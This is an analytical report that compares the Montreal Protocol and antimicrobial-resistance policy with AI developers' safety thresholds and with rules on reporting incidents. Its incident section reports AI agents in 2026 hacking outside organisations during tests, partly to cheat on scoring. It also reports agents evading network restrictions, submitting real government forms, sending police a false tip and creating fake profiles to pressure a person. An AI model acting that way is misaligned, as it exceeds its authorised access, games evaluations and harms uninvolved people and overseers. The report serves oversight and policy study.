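The original Montreal Protocol was fairly weak. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and it was signed before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole. But it included a way to tighten its limits. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. The parties can then adjust the schedule for any chemical already on the list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds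 vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every party about six months after formal notice, without ratification.

In 1990 the parties replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Countries have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls.

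The adjustment procedure doesn't explain all of the treaty's success, because CFCs were a much easier problem than carbon dioxide. Only a few chemical companies made them. The largest, DuPont, had opposed regulation for years, but it could sell the replacements and in 1988 promised to stop making CFCs. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and rich countries created a fund that has since paid them more than $4 billion towards the cost of switching. Any country that stayed outside the treaty faced restrictions on trade in the chemicals.

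The procedure did affect timing, though. Governments could accept a modest limit in 1987, before the science was settled, because they had a quick way to strengthen it. If each change had needed ratification, as Kyoto's second round did, the tighter schedules would probably have come years later.

Even after this success, the accumulated CFCs will take decades to clear from the air, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover only around 2066, nearly 80 years after the treaty. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments added them to the treaty in 2016.

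### How sensible prescriptions add up to resistance

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, ten of which carry a mutation that protects them from an antibiotic. If the drug kills all but one in ten million of the others, about 100 ordinary bacteria survive alongside the ten resistant ones. The resistant share has risen from one in a hundred million to one in eleven, and when the survivors multiply, their descendants inherit the protection. The drug also raises the resistant share among the harmless bacteria in a patient's gut, and because bacteria can pass genes to each other, even between species, that resistance can later spread to dangerous ones.

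Resistant bacteria spread through hospitals, farms, food, travel and water. *Ghana steps up efforts to combat antimicrobial resistance* (Ghanaian Times, 2026) reports that researchers found *E. coli* resistant to important antibiotics in two of the country's rivers, at 10 to 100 times the World Health Organization's guideline level for irrigation with wastewater.

A doctor who sees a feverish patient often can't tell whether the cause is a bacterium or a virus. Prescribing an antibiotic is often the right decision for the patient, because it might save them, while the extra resistance from one prescription is tiny and will mostly affect strangers. A farmer who treats a whole flock because a few birds are sick is in a similar position. Across billions of doses, these decisions make the drugs less effective for everyone. But banning antibiotics would be absurd, and many people in poor countries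 still die because they can't get them.

Bacterial resistance was associated with more than 4.7 million deaths in 2021, according to a WHO figure reported in *AMR* (Obinna, 2026). This count includes every death in which a resistant infection played a part. A narrower count, limited to people who would have survived if the drugs had worked, is more than a million a year. Express Pharma's *AMR Benchmark 2026* (2026) gives forecasts for 2050 of nearly 2 million deaths a year on the narrow count and more than 8 million on the broad one. All these figures depend heavily on modelling, because many of the worst-affected countries do little testing.

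### Counting resistance without reducing it

The WHO launched its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System in 2015 to collect comparable national data. Participation rose from 25 countries in 2016 to 104 in 2023. According to the WHO's 2025 report on the system, about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant in 2023, and resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40 per cent of the monitored drug-microbe combinations. But nearly half of countries sent no data for 2023, and about half of those that did lacked the means to produce reliable figures.

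Even existing surveillance is fragile. Ghana built up much of its laboratory capacity with grants from the Fleming Fund, a British aid programme. The grants have ended, and the health ministry now says it will try to include the work in its own budget, "subject to available resources".

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration with targets for 2030:

- 10 per cent fewer deaths associated with bacterial resistance than the 4.95 million estimated for 2019
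- funded national action plans in at least 60 per cent of countries
- 70 per cent of human antibiotic use from the WHO's "Access" group, mostly older drugs that are less likely to drive resistance
- testing capacity for priority bacteria and fungi in 80 per cent of countries

The declaration also called for $100 million to get national plans started, a small sum for a problem of this size. An early draft included a 30 per cent cut in farm use of antimicrobials, but in the final text governments pledge only to strive to reduce it "meaningfully". Two years later, Obinna reports, a senior WHO official said the gap between pledges and implementation "remains wide".

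Governments have also struggled to set up a counterpart to the IPCC for antimicrobial resistance. A UN advisory group recommended an independent evidence panel in 2019, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*. The 2024 declaration asked four international agencies to establish it in 2025. South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025) gives the planned launch date as 10 December 2025, but the event that day only advanced discussions about the panel. In November 2026, the agencies expected to launch it that December at a ministerial conference in Abuja, which had been moved from June.

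Its designers have tried to avoid some of the IPCC's slowness. A draft from November 2025 has a committee of 30 independent experts make the decisions, and involves governments less directly than an earlier version did (Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID, 2025). That should make the panel quicker, but governments may find its conclusions easier to ignore if they haven't approved them. Seven years is still a long time to spend setting up a body to assess evidence, especially when much of the useful evidence already exists.

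### British farms and new antibiotics

British agriculture is a rare case of a large, measured reduction in antibiotic use. *‘Exemplary example’ of antibiotic stewardship needed from ruminant sector* (Simpson, 2026) reports a speech in which the veterinarian Lord Trees said that use in food-producing animals had fallen by 57 per cent since 2014. Trees said that the industry had made the entire reduction voluntarily, on top of a legal ban since 2006 on using antibiotics to make animals grow faster.

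The farmers' voluntary agreement seems to have worked better than the tobacco industry's, which mainly served to delay regulation. Farmers can replace many antibiotics with vaccines, cleaner housing and better management and still sell the same meat, while cigarette companies had no comparable way to protect their profits. The government also published antibiotic sales every year, so anyone could check whether the farmers were keeping their word.

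Progress in human medicine was much harder. The Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025) found that Britain had made "very little progress" in reducing resistant infections in people under its 2019–24 plan, despite spending more than £560 million on its resistance programme over four years. The next plan set less ambitious targets. Scheduled reviews carry this risk, because a government that misses a target can use the next review to set an easier one.

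Reducing antibiotic use only slows resistance, so medicine also needs new drugs. New antibiotics are a poor investment for companies because doctors should prescribe them as rarely as possible. The American company Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in 2019, less than a year after regulators approved its new antibiotic. Express Pharma reports that large research-based companies' antimicrobial pipelines have shrunk by 35 per cent since 2021, although seven late-stage projects across the industry look innovative.

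England's National Health Service has tried to solve this by buying antibiotics on subscription. Starting in 2022, it paid up to £10 million a year for each of two drugs, regardless of how much its doctors used. The company gets a predictable income and has no reason to push sales. The Public Accounts Committee calls the model world-leading. But Britain buys only a few per cent of the world's medicines, so its payments can't support the development of a new drug unless larger countries do something similar. Grants for early research help pay for discovering drugs, but they don't solve the problem that bankrupted Achaogen, which already had an approved drug.

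### What carries over to AI

Slowing AI down would reduce the flow of new capabilities, but the stock would keep growing. Even at half the pace of progress, the best systems would become more capable every year. A slowdown reduces the danger only if researchers use the time to solve safety problems faster than new ones appear. The buildup is especially clear with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, so a pause on new releases would leave them all in circulation.

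The analogy is limited because AI risk has no unit of measurement like parts per million of carbon dioxide. So a regulator can't work out how much more capability society could absorb before serious damage, or how many years of delay would use up that margin.

The timetables fit AI worst of all. METR's time horizon for software tasks has recently doubled about every four months. If that pace continued for the five years between Paris pledges, the horizon would double 15 times, growing nearly 33,000-fold. It would double nine times in three years, the gap between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and its first major tightening. The time horizon measures only some abilities, and real-world effects are unlikely to grow as fast, but even an annual review looks slow at that pace. The International AI Safety Report, AI's nearest equivalent to an IPCC assessment, has to work much faster than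 the IPCC does.

The Montreal procedure could still be useful at a faster pace. Legislators could set an initial limit and let a regulator tighten it when an expert body reports new evidence, without passing a new law each time. But a regulator who can tighten limits quickly may also be able to loosen them quickly. Under the Montreal Protocol, the pressure mostly favoured stricter limits, because substitutes kept improving and their makers wanted to sell them. AI companies have a strong commercial interest in looser ones. The law could reduce this risk by requiring a slower process to loosen limits than to tighten them.

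Because few companies develop frontier AI, it is more like CFCs than like carbon dioxide or antibiotics. A government can inspect a handful of companies far more easily than millions of drivers or prescribers, and an agreement needs fewer parties. This advantage may not last. Once a capability is available in open-weight models and from many smaller firms, controlling it becomes more like controlling antibiotics, with huge numbers of users who each have a good reason for what they do. Governments therefore have most to gain from regulating a dangerous capability while only a few companies have it.

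Substitutes are harder to find for AI than they were for refrigerants. DuPont's customers wanted cold refrigerators and didn't care which gas kept them cold, but AI customers want the capability itself. A safer alternative may exist for some dangers. Very few customers need a model that can help design a pathogen, for example, so a developer could remove that ability and lose little revenue. But if the danger comes from a general ability to plan and act, a safer product may also be less useful. Governments might then have to support restraint, perhaps by guaranteeing access to the benefits of AI for countries that agree not to build the most dangerous systems, or by funding safety work that no customer will buy.

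The case for acting early is also less clear for AI than for climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so an early cut almost never targets the wrong thing, whereas an early AI rule could easily regulate a design that developers abandon within two years. This is a good argument against detailed and permanent rules, but a much weaker one against modest limits that regulators can revise, like those governments adopted for CFCs while the science was still uncertain.

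## AI developers' safety thresholds, 2023 to 2026: did caution hold as capability rose?

Since 2023 the leading AI developers have published safety thresholds, which are capability levels at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. These can be revised as evidence arrives, like the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs, but each company writes, applies and revises its own. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. By late 2026, models had reached or approached several thresholds, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had rewritten their policies. A company can find it hard to tell whether it is revising its rules sensibly or becoming complacent, because people get used to a slowly growing risk without noticing.

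### How people get used to things

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) measured this for the weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They took 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted the ones about the weather in each county and week. They compared local temperatures with the averages for the same place and time of year in the 1980s. People tweeted more about unusual extremes, but the effect wore off. After about five consecutive years of unusual cold, people no longer tweeted more about it. They judged what was normal mainly by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

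People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures but still minded them as much. After five to ten years of exposure, the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather was still worse in extreme temperatures. Moore and colleagues also applied their estimates to a projection of severe warming this century. People's expectations would adjust so quickly that 26 per cent of years would seem cooler than expected. The study doesn't show whether any of this changes what people think about climate change, as Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out.

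How a gradual change is presented also affects how serious people think it is. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people one of two kinds of graph about a fictional town, giving either the average winter temperature each year from 1939 to 2019 or only whether the lake had frozen. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for the temperature graph. In a second experiment with 398 people, both sets of data changed at a constant rate, but 73 per cent of those shown lake data thought they saw an abrupt change, compared with 56 per cent of those shown temperatures.

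Like the lake graph, a safety threshold turns a gradual rise into a yes-or-no event, which people are more likely to notice. It can also mislead them in the same way, because the risk may not have jumped when a model crossed the threshold.

### Challenger

Even experts whose job is to look for danger can get used to it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen such seals erode on earlier flights. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how they came to accept the damage, which she calls the normalisation of deviance. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They dismissed the most unusual damage as unlikely to happen again, and they often took recurring damage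 as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. At each review, engineers compared the latest damage with what had been accepted at earlier reviews, so the standard drifted without anyone deciding to lower it.

This could happen without anyone hiding anything. NASA's pre-launch review had four levels and was adversarial and open to everyone, but senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for their analysis. The internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking. NASA halted flights for obvious threats such as a cracked fuel duct, but it didn't make time for a thorough study of ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

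After the Challenger accident, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and the safety offices at its centres still got their funding from the activities they oversaw. Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost the shuttle Columbia to a problem with foam debris that it had come to accept in much the same way.

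### What forty safe steps prove

If each new AI model carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of releasing 40 models safely is 0.98^40, or about 45 per cent. Forty safe releases are therefore weak evidence that the risk is zero. Someone who initially thought a 2 per cent risk and no risk were equally likely should, after 40 safe releases, still believe there is a 31 per cent chance that the risk is 2 per cent.

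Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the risk of the next step from a record of safe steps. It assumes that every step has the same unknown risk, and that before the first step every value of that risk was equally likely. After *n* safe steps, the estimated risk of the next one is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 42 after 40 steps. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger, so the rule gives 1 in 26. Some NASA managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000, but 24 flights are too few to support an estimate that low.

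Laplace's rule is unreliable when the steps aren't alike, and each new AI model is meant to be more capable than the last. Suppose the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every five steps. There is an 84 per cent chance of getting through the first 40 steps safely, but the next ten carry a 41 per cent chance of disaster. At step 41, the rule estimates the risk at 2.4 per cent, close to the true 2.6 per cent. After ten more safe steps, its estimate has fallen to 1.9 per cent, while the true risk has risen to 10 per cent.

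Nobody knows the real risk per model or whether it rises this way, but a developer can't settle the question by pointing to its record.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described a public commitment not to train or deploy a model that could do catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

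Anthropic had loosened the details of its safety policy earlier. Reviewing the policy's first year, it admitted several small lapses. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The October 2024 version lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It also dropped a requirement for a sixfold safety margin between tested models and a threshold, because the science of testing couldn't support such a precise figure. The May 2025 version narrowed the security standard, which Anthropic first applied that month, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model.

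Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the promise to pause. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but warned that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen".

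Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the new version. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't prove they were dangerous either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. Third, some safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, such as protecting models against the most capable state hackers.

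Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to delay in two situations, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

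These conditions will rarely hold. Amodei says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the second condition fails if a single competitor is careless. The old policy required a pause unless Anthropic could show adequate safeguards, whereas the new one lets it proceed unless it has strong evidence about its rivals, which it admits it will often lack. In other cases, Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing, but it does not promise to.

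### Moving the threshold

The wording of the thresholds changed too. In February, the threshold for automated AI research was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, which may grow much less than researchers' productivity. By July, it had dropped the fixed period as a baseline. Progress must now reach double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without a significant contribution from AI. AI must also be a plausible main cause, and the acceleration must look likely to continue. If normal progress meant a ninefold gain in effective computing power each year, doubling that rate would mean about an 81-fold gain each year. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also cross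 the threshold.

Under the July version, Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose. A company whose research depends heavily on AI is still more exposed to sabotage by a misaligned model, whether or not progress accelerates, but a separate threshold covers that danger.

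METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic was too imprecise to show whether progress had reached a twofold threshold. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). That AI-written summary used only the headline and introduction of the Financial Times article, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic did.

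The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons became stricter about the scale of damage and looser about how much the model must contribute. The February wording covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to replace one of a few world-leading specialists. A model that helped such a team a great deal without replacing the specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

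### OpenAI's framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and persuasion. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could develop one further only if its risk was rated high or lower.

The April 2025 revision kept only the High and Critical levels and stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through other policies. A High model needed sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development as well. OpenAI had not specified what would be sufficient at Critical, and the framework required it to halt development at that level until it did. The revision also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without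 comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and on 3 September it began releasing the model with its most advanced cyber features restricted. The 2023 rules rated models after safeguards, so the release could have complied with them if the restricted version scored medium. Under both the 2023 rules and the later version, whether a release is allowed depends on whether the restrictions work, which OpenAI judges itself. This is a reason to decide what counts as sufficient safeguards before anyone knows what a model can do or how much money it might earn.

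### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed valuable work in 2026. In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September it paused training of its most capable models again after another agent evaded network restrictions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations over the summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

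These decisions are good evidence that both companies would accept delay when something had clearly gone wrong. But NASA also stopped for clear threats, and ambiguous evidence is a harder test of whether a developer will stop.

Anthropic's next delay comes closer to passing that test. In an essay on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic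 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Six weeks is a meaningful delay, but not a long one. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27 per cent in six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that outsiders never saw the original start date and can't check when the delay ends. In its share prospectus on 26 October, Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month. It released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

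Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The company decides which research counts as safety work, so this rule is equally hard for outsiders to check.

### Learning or slippage?

A revision can fairly be judged by whether it followed from evidence about the danger or from the difficulty of complying. By this standard, replacing fixed tests with a broader case for safety mostly reflected learning, since models had begun to pass the old tests without clearly being dangerous. The April clarification also reflected learning, because readers had found a real ambiguity. Anthropic also acted cautiously when it applied its stronger biological safeguards without proof that its models needed them.

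The longer interval between assessments allows time for better tests, which are worth waiting for, but at a four-month doubling time, models' time horizons nearly triple in six months. A large enough increase in effective computing power also triggers an assessment, which reduces the problem. There was a reasonable argument for narrowing the security standard, which was that someone seeking a weapon was more likely to trick a model than to steal it. But Anthropic made the change in the month it first had to meet the standard, which is when outsiders should be most suspicious.

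Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was slippage. In 2023 it had hoped that governments would act by the time the hardest safeguards were necessary, and it later learned not to count on that. It may also be right that pausing while others continued would make the world less safe. But it already had competitors in 2023, and none of its reasons showed that a highly capable model without adequate safeguards was less dangerous than it had thought. The promise mattered most when safeguards were hard to achieve, and Anthropic withdrew it as that point approached. OpenAI's clause about competitors has the same weakness, though its conditions are stricter.

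Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, lists the loss of unilateral commitments among his complaints. In Zvi's account, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answers with a list of sacrifices, including strict filtering of biological questions and the delayed release of the Mythos model. Zvi accepts that these were sacrifices, but argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example pushes rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the best current practices are still "woefully inadequate".

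The lists are hard to compare because they cover different things. Anthropic's decisions in late 2026 were more cautious than its policy required, so caution hadn't disappeared. But it now depended more on the people in charge, who could change their minds or leave.

### Making limits harder to loosen

A threshold is most useful if its wording, baseline and measurement method are fixed before a model gets close to it. Developers will still need to correct mistakes, but changes could apply only to later models, so that no company could redefine a threshold while deciding whether its newest model had crossed it. The policy should also cover unclear results. For example, stronger safeguards could become compulsory once the upper end of the confidence interval reached the threshold. The upper end of METR's estimate was 2.8, so a threshold of 2 would have triggered those safeguards.

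Fixed goals can work. In February Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological safeguards as all the participants in its public bug-bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October. But Anthropic expected to be able to meet it, and a limit that could stop a release is a much harder test.

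Outside approval would help with that. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve a report if its case for proceeding relies heavily on competitors' actions. Since April the trust has been able to demand an external review, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, external review is required only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged highly capable. The board needs only to consult the trust before changing the policy that sets these rules.

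NASA's history suggests that reviewers also need their own funding and direct access to the evidence. Amodei has proposed laws that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies and let regulators block unsafe training or releases. If Congress passed such a law, a developer could no longer exempt itself from a limit by revising its own policy.

Explaining each change in writing takes little effort, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a changelog. But a changelog compares each version of a policy with the one before it, and NASA's standards drifted through the same kind of comparison. Developers should also compare every new version with the 2023 original and have an outside reviewer say whether the policy has become stricter or looser overall.

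## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the rules for reporting them

Outside reviewers can challenge a developer's standards only if they know what has gone wrong. In 2026, AI agents (systems that use tools such as web browsers to carry out long tasks) repeatedly used other organisations' computers in ways those organisations had not agreed to. No one is known to have been killed or injured. But the organisations often found out weeks or months later, and California's AI safety law did not cover even the most serious attack.

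### What the agents did

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. OpenAI traced it to its own agents a week after it ended. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. METR, which investigated separately, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

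Anthropic then checked its records of more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations, as *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 orgs during tests* reports. Such incidents are easy to miss. If each break-in happened in a single run, someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, a question Anthropic had not answered the first time.

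Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed in August that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people during one of its tests. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes an agent that created fake online profiles to pressure a volunteer who maintained an open-source project.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company executive, describes two more breaches. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached an outside system in May. OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach of its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened.

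Other incidents involved no hacking. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live website and submitted it. Anthropic's models filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department this way, and the department processed none of them. On 18 July another Claude model, working through randomly chosen websites, told Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it.

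Outsiders discovered some of the activity. Four researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between May and July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and that some of the agents also probed the site for security flaws. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had unsuccessfully attacked a US Education Department site, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

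| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice or public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 20 July | OpenAI on 21 July |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Late July | 30 July |
| Gemini breaches an outside system | May 2026 | – | About four months later |
| OpenAI agents breach Australia's Medicare portal | – | – | 84 days later |
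| Agents use a German wiki | 11 May–2 July 2026 | By outside researchers | By 7 September |
| Claude models file 20 visa applications | 19 in August, one in May | Late September 2026 | 8–9 October |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

It is uncertain which year the 19 visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates them to August 2025, while other accounts mention August without a year. If PJ Media is right, more than 13 months passed before the State Department heard about them.

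Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives firmer dates for the Philadelphia incident. The police didn't hear about the tip for 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about it for the first 72. Under most reporting laws, the deadline runs from discovery, so even a rule requiring instant notice would have saved only nine days.

Nobody knows how many incidents there were. TechRadar reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 between July and October, but its own count is over 80. About half reached someone outside the company. Without an agreed definition of an incident, it is hard to say which count is better.

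### How aviation learns from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics now send its Aviation Safety Reporting System about 100,000 reports a year, and it has received more than two million.

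NASA's analysts can phone the person who made a report for details before they remove anything that would identify that person. They alert the FAA and airlines to urgent hazards and publish the lessons in a monthly bulletin and a searchable database. The FAA can't use a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

A pilot who reports within ten days also avoids a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This immunity applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA hadn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record.

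In this system, people know what to report and can do so without much fear. Specialists work out the causes, everyone exposed to the same danger hears about them, and someone changes a chart, a procedure or a machine. That last step can fail even when the others work. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that helicopters and airliners had come dangerously close there 15,214 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

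Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports might mean that people are making more mistakes or that they are more honest about them. To measure how often a problem occurs, a regulator has to collect data automatically, as airlines do with flight recorders. The AI equivalent is searching the logs. Anthropic's review of 141,000 runs gives a rough rate as well as a list of incidents, provided the search caught everything.

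AI companies learned from one another in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases and find three. But this happened because the Hugging Face attack was news around the world. A report that only the government saw wouldn't have had that effect. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, which is formal notice to an authority, from information sharing, which is continual among developers, researchers and governments. Most new AI laws deal with incident reporting.

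### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. Several proposals are before Congress, including the AI Incident Reporting Act.

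| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Near misses | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a new state office | Close to California's | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
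| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights; the code includes serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Only as background to a serious incident | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Developers of models that the Commerce Department selects, to that department | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days from discovery; the department then has 48 hours to tell Congress about the worst | Partly | $2 million |

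SB 53 has four triggers for reporting an incident, and three of them depend on death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Hugging Face attack therefore fell outside the law. An earlier bill, SB 1047, defined incidents more broadly and could have covered a model acting in ways no user had asked for, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, calls narrowing the definition a mistake.

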